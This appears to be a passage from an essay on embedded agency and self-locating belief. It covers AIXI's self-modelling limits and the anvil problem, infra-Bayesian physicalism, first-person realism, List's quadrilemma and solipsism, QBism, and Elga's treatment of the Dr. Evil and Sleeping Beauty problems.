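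AIXI's hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI, because they cover only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's behaviour in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this limit to an AIXI agent that meets another one. The second agent is part of the first one's environment, so the first agent's hypotheses do not include its true environment, and the guarantees that depend on realizability no longer apply.

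### The anvil problem

Suppose an approximation of AIXI runs on a computer that controls a robot arm, with an anvil within reach. It might drop the anvil on the computer to see what happens. A person in its place would refrain because she would expect to die. AIXI has no hypothesis in which the agent is destroyed and the world continues. Every program it considers outputs percepts in response to its actions, including the actions it supposes it will take after the anvil lands.

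The closest thing to death among these hypotheses is a program that stops producing output. In a discussion of his essay *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that even this describes the end of everything rather than a world without AIXI. The essay treats "immortalism" as one of three signs of the same fault, along with "preference solipsism" (AIXI cares only about what reaches it through its input channel) and a lack of self-improvement.

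It is less clear that AIXI would behave badly as a result. One of Bensinger's readers imagined an AIXI agent spread over machines in several cities. It could learn that whenever someone destroys the machine in New York, its picture of New York goes blank and its equipment there stops responding. Another reader replied that the agent has no reason to mind, since a blank picture is just another percept. The first answered that even an agent that fully understood its own mortality should not care much about losing a machine unless the loss made its goals harder to achieve. If it did, AIXI could learn that too, and might avoid anvils without representing its own death.

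Engineers could help protect the agent by giving it a low reward whenever something threatens its hardware, much as pain protects animals. A parent in the same discussion remarked that his children would have maimed themselves long ago without supervision, so an accurate view of one's place in nature may not be what keeps people safe. Bensinger agreed that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually acquired one.

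A modified AIXI ignores the record of its past actions and instead works out which actions it would have chosen. If engineers interfere with its circuits, it sees that its arm does not always do what it chose. It can then learn which physical events stop the arm from following its choices, and it may conclude that an anvil would do so permanently. The modified agent can therefore avoid the anvil without representing its choices as the product of a computer, but it first needs a period of harmless tampering, and it must approximate AIXI very well.

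### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious repair is to stop treating the actions as free inputs and apply Solomonoff prediction to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so that the agent's hypotheses have to explain both. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this fails. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent "joint AIXI" and prove some results about what it can learn.

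Joint AIXI's actions still come from a process that is not among its hypotheses, because the agent is harder to compute than anything it considers. Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about such actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They then look at a very simple environment that returns each action as the percept, so that an agent that sends 0 receives 0. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives to the same run stays above a fixed positive number.

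Ordinary AIXI's predictor updates only on percepts, while Joint AIXI's also updates on actions. Joint AIXI increases the weight of any hypothesis that predicted the action well, even if the hypothesis predicts percepts poorly. In effect, the agent takes its own choice as evidence about what kind of world it is in, as in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would indicate.

A small correction removes the failure in many cases. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the probability the predictor gives the correct next percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments with randomness, but think it unlikely.

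These theorems do not show that the repair fails in practice, because no program could generate the troublesome sequence of actions, and joint AIXI itself might never produce it. The theorems are about predicting percepts, so they also do not show that the repair solves the anvil problem. The correction may even make that problem worse, because rescaling removes the missing probability, which represented the possibility that the interaction ends and was the nearest thing to death in the model. Other proposals use devices called reflective oracles, or have the agent predict its own policy.

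### Putting the agent's computation inside the hypothesis

Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a reasoner that can treat its own computations as processes in the world. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces the problem with an imaginary agent called Cai that experiences a sequence of colours in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

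Cai has two hypotheses that fit all the colours so far. On hypothesis A, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, but the laws for how tiles change are complicated and full of exceptions. On hypothesis B, the only change that ever happens is that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics, and they predict different future colours.

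A builder therefore has to decide how much complexity to allow in the bridge. If extra complexity carries no penalty, Cai could claim that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some complex experience. If the builder allows only the simplest bridges, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences. Fixing the bridge in advance is also risky, because Cai could not correct a mistake in it. Cai has already made a mistake about itself by identifying itself with a single black tile, which could not carry out its reasoning.

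AIXI also needs an easily overlooked bridge between physics and its observations. A program that simulates physics still has to find the camera in the simulation and convert its state into pixels. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, suspect that the description of this link is longer than the laws of physics. If so, a preference for short programs does not fully capture our preference for simple laws. A thousand extra bits add only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes for a Solomonoff predictor, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learning algorithms can do far worse, just as the time needed to guess a password grows exponentially with its length.

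They have two further objections to agents that stand outside their world. First, "all the pixels go black" is a simple event from the agent's standpoint, so a hypothesis on which the laws of nature change at that moment is only slightly longer than one on which they don't. The agent would then have to take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera might break physics. Second, the agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot favour a theory such as evolution for explaining that existence. This second objection also applies to critical agential ontology, to the extent that it treats agency as basic.

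Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to derive the bridge instead of adding it by hand. A hypothesis in this framework is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and about what every program in a large collection would output. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical facts would have been different if the program's output had been different. The agent's own code is one of the programs, so the agent locates itself by determining where, and on what inputs, the universe is running that code.

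Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The lamp carries partial information about the output. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.6, and the bridge transform implies that the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but gives no lower limit. A closer look at the lamp might always reveal further traces of the program, so although the agent can establish that the universe is running a computation, it can never rule this out.

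The agent has to be uncertain about outputs without having a definite probability for each, so ordinary credences won't work here. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, there is no other output to consider, and under the transform the universe always counts as running the sum. Infra-Bayesianism represents this uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. Kosoy adds that an agent inside the universe needs such a theory anyway, because it can never hold a full description of something larger than itself.

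The framework can express the hypothesis that AIXI lacks, since it includes possibilities in which the universe runs the agent's code on no further inputs. But it restricts what the agent can want, because the agent's loss must never increase when the universe runs more computations. For example, an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room must rank having neither as the worst outcome, or tied for worst, and having both as the best, or tied for best. For any agent in this framework, nothing can be worse than the destruction of the universe, but people can easily imagine worse outcomes. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory, and says that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

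## Whether a first-person starting point leads to solipsism

AIXI and critical agential ontology both begin with one agent's observations and actions, which raises the worry that such an account can never reach anything beyond the agent. But the inference from "I reason from my standpoint" to "only I am real" is invalid. A surveyor may measure every distance in a corridor from where she stands, but it does not follow that the corridor has no length once she leaves. Solipsism requires further premises, and some philosophers hold premises that bring them close to it.

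### Starting from experience without stopping there

Carnap built his system on one subject's experience, which Friedman (2012) calls its "autopsychological basis" in *Epistemology in the Aufbau*, but he denied that this leads to solipsism. The system has a single undefined relation, which holds between two momentary experiences when the subject remembers the earlier one as similar in some respect to the later one, for example because both included a blue patch in the same part of the visual field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nothing in the system marks these experiences as "mine". Carnap uses that word when he explains the system from outside, but inside it he defines the subject of experience only at a late stage, so he does not start with a self and then try to reach what lies beyond it.

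Carnap still had to explain how private experience could yield a science that everyone shares. He answered that science describes only structure, the pattern of relations between things. He compared it to a railway map with no names on it. A traveller could still work out which dot is which station by finding the junctions where eight lines meet and counting the stops between each junction and its neighbours. Similarly, two people's sensations of blue might differ in themselves but occupy the same place in the pattern. This explains how two subjects could agree, but Carnap's construction does not prove that there are two subjects. He did not need such a proof, because he was choosing an order of definitions.

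Ludwig Wittgenstein made a stronger claim in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), that solipsism "strictly carried out coincides with pure realism". He compared the subject to an eye. We do not see our own eye in our visual field, and we cannot infer from anything in the field that an eye sees it. If the solipsist's "I" is likewise not one of the things in the world, it shrinks to a point without extension, and what remains is the world. A solipsist who says "the world is my world" then counts the same things as real as the realist does. However, Wittgenstein's remark concerns an "I" at the limit of the world, and an embedded agent is also an object inside the world, so the surveyor's model of the building should include her own legs and memory.

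Critical agential ontology is subjectivist in a more ordinary sense than idealism. Like Bayesianism, it describes reasoning from a given subject's perspective. It does not claim, as idealism does, that everything is mental, and its hypotheses are about matches, falling objects and computers.

A more radical view, perspective-based reasoning, holds that every description of the world has to start from some perspective. When I analyse the world from my perspective, I am the only conscious thing in it, and you are a complicated machine whose behaviour physics could in principle explain. The roles are reversed when we analyse it from yours. A claim is objective to the extent that it holds from many perspectives, as "the Moon exists" does. Defenders of the view deny that it is solipsistic, because it treats all perspectives as equally sound, even those of inanimate objects such as pencils.

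This avoids saying that only I exist, but it means that no single description can contain two conscious subjects. No single analysis can include "You and I are both in pain", although people believe such things every day. Critics also doubt that taking a perspective means assuming that a mind occupies it. For example, a programmer looking for a bug may ask what input the program receives and what it will do next without assuming that the program is conscious.

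### What compression can settle

Solomonoff prediction seems to offer a more direct argument against solipsism, since it favours short explanations. Suppose the surveyor has recorded 1,000 bits of observations, and compare two programs that reproduce them:

- The first contains a 100-bit law that generates the history of the whole building, and a 20-bit address for the place from which she observes it. It is 120 bits long, so its weight is 2^−120.
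- The second is a bare list of the 1,000 bits, with a weight of 2^−1000.

The first program therefore has 2^880 (roughly 10^265) times the weight of the second. It also predicts her next observation, whereas the list has to grow by one bit each time she looks.

The first program also needs instructions for turning the state of the building into observations, which these figures leave out. Kosoy and Appel suspect that such instructions are longer than the laws of physics. If they took up 500 bits, the program would be 620 bits long and still 2^380 times as heavy as the list. If chance events that the law could not predict added another 300 bits, the program would be only 2^80 times as heavy. The law also has no advantage at the start, since after the first 100 bits of observation the list is 20 bits shorter than the law and the address together. If the observations were coin tosses, no law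 could be expected to give a shorter program than the list.

The argument counts against the idea that experience is a sequence with no underlying order. The shorter program describes an entire building and includes the surveyor's standpoint only as an address. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million places (2^20). With a different address, the same law yields what someone standing elsewhere would observe.

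But a more careful solipsist can accept all of this. She uses the equations and the address to predict what she will see, but she treats them only as a calculating device and holds that nothing exists except the observations they predict. Her program is the same 120 bits as the realist's, so it has the same weight and makes the same predictions, and no observation could favour one view over the other.

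The realist can still object that the law treats a million places alike, while the solipsist thinks that only one of them contains anything real and cannot explain why that one. The solipsist can answer that she believes in fewer things. We cannot decide by counting bits whether to prefer fewer things or fewer unexplained exceptions. I find the realist's objection stronger, but it now rests on a judgement about plausibility and no longer on compression.

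The two may also act differently. If the solipsist predicts that her colleague will scream when scalded, but thinks nobody will feel the pain, she has less reason to be careful with the kettle.

### Egocentric presentism

Most people would rather boiling water spilled on someone else's hand than on their own. Most also want less pain in the world, and the two preferences conflict when sparing themselves means that several strangers suffer. The philosopher Caspar Hare developed a theory that would reconcile them. In *Are You Special?*, Markosian reviews the theory and rejects it.

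Hare calls his theory egocentric presentism. Everyone agrees that each person's experiences are present to that person. Hare adds that one person's experiences, and the things that person experiences, are simply present, without being present *to* anyone. He takes himself to be that person, but he thinks each of us can sensibly think the same of ourselves. He models the theory on the A-theory of time, which holds that one moment is really present, not just present relative to itself. If present pain is worse than pain that is not present, I can prefer that a stranger be scalded rather than me and still be aiming at the greater good.

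Markosian replies that wanting to make one's preferences consistent is no reason to believe a metaphysical theory. He has many preferences that do not fit together and does not see this as much of a problem.

Hare's main argument concerns personal identity. In his example, surgeons replace Adam's brain with a crude silicon device that supports only minimal perception, and at the same moment a duplicate of Adam comes into existence in the next room. Hare thinks that Adam, looking ahead, could expect to have either the experiences of the man with the silicon brain or those of the duplicate. Considering the case from outside, Hare is also convinced that Adam could not *be* the man with the silicon brain, because he thinks a person survives only through psychological continuity. Egocentric presentism makes these judgements compatible, since presence might jump from Adam to somebody who is not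 Adam.

Markosian has a simpler way to reconcile them. Nobody should be certain about the metaphysics of identity, and a person can reasonably give some credence to each of two incompatible views. Adam's expectations might reflect only that uncertainty.

Hare also asks the reader to forget who they are and attend to whatever appears, such as a telephone or an itch. These things seem to be present before one thinks of a person to whom they are present. But the exercise is bound to leave out other people, because it begins by setting aside everything one knows about them. Markosian points out that our full evidence supports the view that each of us is one conscious organism among many, including salamanders and seals, and that presence is a relation between an experience and an organism.

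It is unclear how solipsistic Hare's theory is. Hare writes that "only one subject world exists", and he counts other creatures as sentient in the sense that they function as sentient creatures do. Yet Conitzer (2020) writes in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* that Hare intends only a weak solipsism, which does not deny other people's consciousness. Conitzer distinguishes several theories of this type. On one, nothing exists beyond a single person's present experience, except perhaps some part of the outer world. On another, the whole universe exists, with all its people and times, and a kind of spotlight falls on one person at one moment. The spotlight might stay with that person for life or move to someone else afterwards. Hare imagines dying a contented philosopher and finding that the next present experiences are those of a battery chicken.

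Other people are far more real on the spotlight version than on the first, but both versions raise Markosian's last question of why presence should attach to this person rather than another.

### First-person realism

Hare's theory is one form of first-person realism, the view that one's own perspective has a special status in reality. Builes, in *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, stresses that this status is only subjective. Just as a contingent fact holds in only some possible worlds and a temporary fact holds at only some times, a subjective fact holds from only some points of view. My perspective is therefore privileged from my point of view but not from yours.

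Giovanni Merlo's version of this view might avoid solipsism. In Builes's notation, which puts the special mental states in capitals, only I have PAIN, but other people are in pain because they have PAIN from their own points of view. They are therefore not zombies, beings that behave like us but have no experience. A zombie would have no point of view, so every attempt to imagine what its life is like would be equally mistaken. Merlo also gives the special status only to mental states. Hare gives it to tables as well, and so has to say whether the back of the table is present too.

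Several of Builes's arguments resemble the case of Lewis's two gods. Suppose David wakes in hospital without his memory and learns that the only two patients are called David and Bob, and that Bob, but not David, will undergo a painful operation at noon. Noon comes, nothing hurts, and he thinks, "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew that Bob would suffer and David would not, so he does not seem to be relieved by either fact. Builes suggests that he is relieved by the first-personal fact that he is David. A-theorists argue in the same way from "Thank goodness that's over!" to facts about what is past and present.

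Another case involves two exactly similar planets in an otherwise empty universe, one of which is about to vanish. From the outside, it is unclear whether there are two possibilities or one possibility under two descriptions. But if you live on one of the planets and your twin lives on the other, there seem to be two possibilities, since you survive in only one.

Lewis could describe both cases without adding any facts to reality. David comes to ascribe to himself the property of being David, and the inhabitant of the doomed universe considers a single world with two centres. Builes anticipates this answer in the case of the planets and insists that the intuition is about what might happen in the world, not about which properties one might have. The argument therefore depends on trusting that intuition over Lewis's account, which already explains the ignorance and the relief.

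A further argument starts from a popular case against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical or rest on physical facts. Many philosophers hold that someone could know every physical fact without knowing what it is like to see red, and conclude that there are facts about experience beyond the physical ones. Builes observes that someone could also know every third-person fact without knowing who they are. If the first gap in knowledge shows that there are additional facts, the second should too.

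David Chalmers, who accepts the first inference, has resisted the second. He argues that even in a wholly objective world, we would expect some truths containing "I" that nobody could work out from the objective facts. Builes replies that the objective facts show only that various people say true things using the word "I", not that *I* exist. This reply is a problem for someone who already argues from gaps in knowledge to gaps in reality, but a philosopher who rejects that inference in the case of colour can reject it here too.

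Builes also appeals to personal identity. If I learn that someone from my home town will be tortured tomorrow, it seems that either I will be the victim or I will not, and no convention about the word "I" could change the answer. Bodily and psychological continuity come in degrees, so neither seems able to give a sharp answer. First-person realists can say that a further fact settles the question. Those who think identity is a matter of degree will say it is a mistake to demand a sharp answer.

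Builes answers the question of why *this* perspective should be the privileged one by saying that the same question arises about the present time and the actual world. Anyone who accepts a privileged world but not a privileged perspective needs to explain the difference. Markosian offers an explanation based on the view, held by many philosophers, that possible worlds are abstract descriptions. On that view, one possible world is actual because it is the only description that the one concrete world makes true. It is hard to see what could single out one person in the same way.

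### List's quadrilemma

First-person realism is not itself solipsism, but List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, identifies the additional claims that would turn it into solipsism. He begins with four claims, each of them plausible at first sight:

- **First-person realism:** each conscious subject has first-personal facts, such as the fact that *I am in pain*.
- **Non-solipsism:** there are at least two real conscious subjects.
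- **Non-fragmentation:** the facts that make up any single world are compossible, meaning that they can hold together.
- **One world:** there is only one world, and it is the whole of reality.

List's version of first-person realism gives first-personal facts to every subject there is, and does not say that any one of them is privileged. Any three of the claims are consistent, but all four are not. The proof can use the surveyor and her colleague across town:

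1. By non-solipsism, the surveyor and at least one other subject, say her colleague, are real.
2. By first-person realism, there are first-personal facts for each of them. Let X be the surveyor's complete conscious state and Y her colleague's. For her it is a fact that *I am in state X*, and for him it is a fact that *I am in state Y*.
3. X and Y are complete states of different subjects, so no one could be in both. There is no perspective from which both facts hold, and they are therefore not compossible.
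4. If a single world contains both facts, non-fragmentation is false. If no single world contains both, there is more than one world, and the claim of one world is false.

The third step depends on the word "complete", because one person can see a screen and a desk at once. It also depends on the facts being first-personal, because "the surveyor is in state X" and "her colleague is in state Y" can both be true.

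An anonymous reviewer objected that the proof needs the further premise that first-personal facts do not reduce to third-person ones. One can be a realist about chairs, for example, and still think that facts about chairs reduce to facts of another kind. If "I am in state X" reduces to "the surveyor is in state X" when the surveyor says it, the conflict disappears. List replies that irreducibility follows from what first-personal facts are. They change when we shift from one subject's perspective to another's, while the third-person facts stay the same, so the third-person facts cannot determine them, as a reduction would require at minimum. He cites Thomas Nagel, who noted that a complete impersonal description of the world would include Thomas Nagel and all his thoughts but would leave out the fact he expresses by saying "I am Thomas Nagel."

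The objection has a second part. Perhaps non-fragmentation requires only that these two facts be compatible:

- There is a perspective, the surveyor's, from which it is true to say "I am in state X".
- There is a perspective, her colleague's, from which it is true to say "I am in state Y".

The two facts are compatible, but List answers that both are third-person facts, since they hold from every perspective. Someone who believes only in facts of this kind has given up first-person realism.

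His replies protect the proof by making the first claim more demanding. That conscious experience always belongs to somebody is close to common ground, but it is much less obvious that reality contains facts that hold for one person and not for another. List acknowledges that the conflict gives us reason to look again at how plausible each claim was. Each way out has its defenders, or at least philosophers who have described it:

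| Claim given up | Theory | What reality is like |
|---|---|---|
| First-person realism | Physicalism and standard dualism | All facts are impersonal, and "I" is one way of presenting them |
| Non-solipsism | Hare's egocentric presentism | There is one subject's world, and it is mine |
| Non-fragmentation | The fragmentalism that Kit Fine describes without endorsing | There is one reality, but its facts do not all fit together |
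| One world | List's many-worlds theory of consciousness | Each subject has a real world, and these worlds share all third-person facts |

The first row includes even dualists. They believe in experiences over and above the physical facts, but they usually describe these experiences as properties that various people have in one objective world. On List's analysis, they too have to deny that there are first-personal facts.

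Solipsism and fragmentalism differ only slightly in Martin Lipman's formulation, where @*s*(*p*) means "*p* holds from the standpoint of subject *s*". If *p* follows from @*s*(*p*) for every subject, reality contains clashing facts and is fragmented, as fragmentalism holds. If *p* follows only when *s* is oneself, the world matches one's own standpoint alone, which is solipsism.

List tentatively prefers the last row. He represents a subject's world as a pair ⟨*w*, *p*⟩, where *w* contains all the third-person facts and *p* is an entire first-person perspective on them, which is much richer than the individual and time marked in an ordinary centred world. The surveyor's world and her colleague's have the same *w* but a different *p*. Both worlds are real, but only one is present for each person. List admits that this is counterintuitive. Builes raises the worry that the view may also lose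 what drew people to first-person realism, the sense that I am special without qualification, not just relative to one world among many.

First-person realism, non-fragmentation and one world together imply that at most one conscious subject is real. The inference from a first-person starting point to solipsism is missing these three premises. Reasoning from a first-person standpoint is a way of forming beliefs, and it does not commit anyone to the view that reality contains first-personal facts. The surveyor can use "I am in a red room" to choose a door while holding that all facts are impersonal. If she accepts first-person realism, she can avoid solipsism only by rejecting non-fragmentation or one world.

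List himself prefers to argue against solipsism from symmetry. Nobody has hard evidence that other people are conscious, and no observation could refute the hypothesis that they are zombies. But I am similar to them in so many ways that it would be odd if I alone had experiences.

### QBism

QBism, an interpretation of quantum theory that grew out of "Quantum Bayesianism", gives the first-person standpoint a place in physics. QBists take the probabilities that quantum theory gives for measurement outcomes to be one agent's credences about the consequences of that agent's own actions, whereas physicists usually take them to be objective. *A QBist reads Merleau-Ponty* (Schack, 2022) explains how a physicist would use the theory under this interpretation.

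In QBism, an agent first chooses something to act on, such as an ion in a trap, and a question, such as whether she will see it emit light at a given moment. She assigns a probability to each answer, a quantum state to the ion, and a measurement operator to each outcome. The Born rule, a central formula of quantum theory, relates the probabilities to the state and the operators. Suppose she gave light a probability of 0.6, but her state and operator imply 0.7. She then has to change at least one of the three, but the rule does not determine which. QBists treat the Born rule as a consistency requirement, like the requirement that credences sum to 1, whereas the usual reading treats it as a law about how often things happen.

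QBists also hold that a measurement outcome comes into existence through the agent's action, rather than revealing a property the ion already had, and that the outcome is personal to that agent. If quantum theory is about my expectations and the outcomes are mine, it is easy to suspect that nothing exists besides me and my experiences.

Schack argues that a quantum state encodes only an agent's expectations about a limited set of outcomes. It does not describe the inner workings of the ion, let alone the universe, so it would be a mistake to infer that whatever the state leaves out does not exist. QBists also define an agent as something that can act freely on parts of the world *external to itself*, with consequences that matter to it. This definition rules out solipsism, but it does so by assuming an external world, not by giving evidence of one.

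Other agents have the same standing as me. I can treat you as a physical system and form expectations about how you will respond to what I do, and you can do the same with me. QBists call this symmetry their "Copernican principle".

Schack applies the principle to the Wigner's friend thought experiment. The friend measures an ion inside a closed laboratory, while Wigner stands outside and assigns a quantum state to the whole laboratory, including her. She has seen the ion emit light and is certain of it, but he may still give each outcome a probability of one half. For a QBist, these probabilities are the credences of two agents with different experiences, so they do not conflict as they would if both described the laboratory itself.

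Some physicists have argued that the friend should also take Wigner's state into account when she makes her predictions. Schack thinks that this privileges Wigner. The friend is an agent too, and should treat Wigner and the laboratory around her as external to herself, just as Wigner treats her. Schack turns the charge of solipsism around by arguing that Wigner behaves like a solipsist if he believes that his quantum state captures everything relevant to his friend's experience.

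This is a good answer to the claim that QBists deny that other agents exist, but a less complete account of the world those agents share. List mentions QBism as one of the few scientific views that depart from the picture of a single world. Schack explicitly rejects any third-person description of the whole. He wants an ontology that starts from first-person experience but includes a real world beyond any one agent's experience, and he acknowledges that developing one "remains a big challenge". He turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that a person can see and touch things only because that person is also visible and tangible.

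## Assigning probabilities to where one is

The surveyor now has two candidate plans of the corridor. One shows three red rooms out of eight, the other shows six, and she gives each plan a credence of 1/2. While she slept, a porter rolled an eight-sided die and carried her to the room with that number. She opens her eyes and sees red. The die gave her a 3/8 chance of a red room on the three-red plan and a 6/8 chance on the six-red plan, so her credence in the three-red plan becomes

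(1/2 × 3/8) ÷ (1/2 × 3/8 + 1/2 × 6/8) = 1/3,

and her credence in the six-red plan becomes 2/3.

The porter could repeat this procedure. In 1,600 runs, half with each layout, she would see red about 900 times, and in about 300 of those cases the building would have three red rooms. The result also depends on how he chose the room. If he had deliberately chosen a red one, she would have learned nothing from seeing red about which plan was right.

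In a version of the case without the porter, technicians build eight copies of the surveyor overnight, one in each room, and give each copy her memories up to the previous evening. When a copy wakes, before she opens her eyes, it still seems natural for her to give each room a credence of 1/8. It is harder to say why, because nobody carried her to a room chosen by a die.

### Elga's indifference principle

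In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga defends the rule that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals could not tell their situations apart from the inside. The restriction to one possible world matters because two worlds might each contain someone with exactly the surveyor's experiences, yet one might be far less plausible than the other. Elga calls it absurd to give them equal credence just because the experiences match. His principle therefore requires the surveyor to divide the credence within each floor plan evenly among the eight copies, but does not determine how to divide credence between the plans.

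His first case involves no copies. O'Leary spends the night locked in the boot of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the earlier awakening. When he wakes, he remembers no previous awakening, but that is no reason to think it is one o'clock, since he would remember none at two either. So O'Leary should be uncertain of the time. To show that he should be exactly evenly divided, Elga uses three cases about a man called Al:

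- **Duplication:** Researchers copy Al in his sleep. In the morning, Al and the copy wake in indistinguishable states.
- **Toss and Duplication:** The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but the result affects nothing.
- **Coma:** The researchers copy Al and toss the same coin. If it lands heads, only Al wakes, and if it lands tails, only the copy does.

An irrelevant coin should not change Al's opinion about who he is, so his credence that he is Al should be the same in Duplication and in Toss and Duplication. Call this credence *a*. His credence in "heads, and I am Al" is then 0.1*a*, and his credence in "tails, and I am the copy" is 0.9(1 − *a*). Suppose he learns that one of these two combinations is the true one. Elga claims that his credence in heads should still be 10%, which means that

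0.1*a* ÷ (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1.

The only solution is *a* = 1/2.

Coma is meant to support the claim about the 10%, because anyone who wakes in Coma knows that one of the two combinations is true, but not which. Elga argues that the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin since the evening before, because he was already sure that someone would wake in this state however the coin landed. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, but the copy would wrongly conclude the same whenever it landed tails.

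Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this reasoning is circular. Suppose Al starts out 90% confident that he is Al. On waking in Coma, he compares 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "heads, and I am Al" with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "tails, and I am the copy", so his credence in heads rises to 50%. This calculation is correct, because the coin now bears on who he is and he already had a view about that. His credence in heads stays at 10% only if his initial credence that he is Al was 1/2, which is what Elga set out to prove.

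Elga replied by email that he could treat the 10% claim as a premise, provided that it is plausible independently of the indifference principle. Azhar and his co-authors do not think it is. Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter either. Exactly one person wakes in each run of Coma, and the coin lands heads in 10% of runs, so whoever wakes does so after heads 10% of the time. But Al wakes only in runs where the coin landed heads. The dispute is about whether Al should think of himself merely as whoever woke up.

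Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects even to this default, because he thinks adopting an indifference principle usually means confusing risk with uncertainty. A coin with a known bias involves risk and justifies a precise credence, but Al's uncertainty about who he is may justify only a range of credences. In the Coma case, his opinion about the coin would then become equally imprecise.

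### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first awakening. She knows all this in advance, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes, and what should it become if she then learns that it is Monday?

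Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argues that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. When she wakes, the coin may have landed heads and the day be Monday, or it may have landed tails and the day be Monday or Tuesday. The two tails situations belong to the same possible world and feel the same, so the indifference principle assigns them equal credence. The principle does not cover the heads situation, which belongs to a different world. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), which also arrives at 1/3, warns against giving all three situations equal credence merely because they feel alike.

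Elga then notes that the researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday evening. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Heads and Monday must therefore have the same credence as tails and Monday, and each of the three situations gets 1/3.

If her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday, and heads is impossible on Tuesday, then her credence in heads on waking is half her credence that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is therefore below 1/2 if she gives any credence to its being Tuesday. The indifference principle is needed only to fix the exact figure.

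Lewis defended a credence of 1/2 in heads in a reply to Elga. He argued that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change that credence. She divides the remaining 1/2 evenly between "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday". If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out "tails and Tuesday", and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. She is then two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads that evening. Lewis accepted this because he thought that learning that it is Monday gives her evidence about the toss.

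Double halvers avoid this conclusion by keeping her credence at 1/2 both times.

| Position | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halver | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halver | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The double halver has to break the usual updating rule. On waking, Beauty has twice as much credence in heads and Monday as in tails and Monday. Both possibilities are consistent with its being Monday, so under that rule learning the day should leave the ratio unchanged, but the double halver changes it to one to one.

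The philosopher Michael Titelbaum raised a further difficulty. Suppose the researchers toss another coin on Tuesday evening, with no effect on the experiment, and Beauty wonders on waking whether *today's* coin will land heads. It will if today is Monday and the first coin lands heads, to which she assigns a credence of 1/2. If today is Tuesday, to which she assigns 1/4, the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, which adds 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Her credence that today's coin will land heads is therefore 5/8, although she knows that both coins are fair. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

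### Bets on the coin

Betting doesn't settle the question, because Beauty's break-even price depends on how many tickets count in each run. Suppose she can buy a ticket at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin lands heads. Over 1,000 runs she wakes about 500 times with heads and 1,000 times with tails. If she always buys, about 500 of her 1,500 tickets pay out, and she breaks even at about 33p per ticket. If the researchers honour and charge for only one ticket per run, about 500 of 1,000 tickets pay out, and she breaks even at 50p.

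The break-even price depends on how the researchers settle the bets, and either credence can produce either price. A halver who buys a ticket at every awakening knows that she will pay twice if the coin lands tails. Her expected gain at price *p* is ½(1 − *p*) − ½(2*p*), which is zero when *p* is 1/3. A thirder who knows that only one ticket per run counts can treat each tails purchase as half a ticket. Her expected gain is ⅓(1 − *p*) − ⅔(½*p*), which is zero when *p* is 1/2. An observer therefore cannot infer her credence from the price she pays without also knowing how she values tickets she may have bought twice. Elga's argument does not rely on bets.

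### Updating when the centre moves

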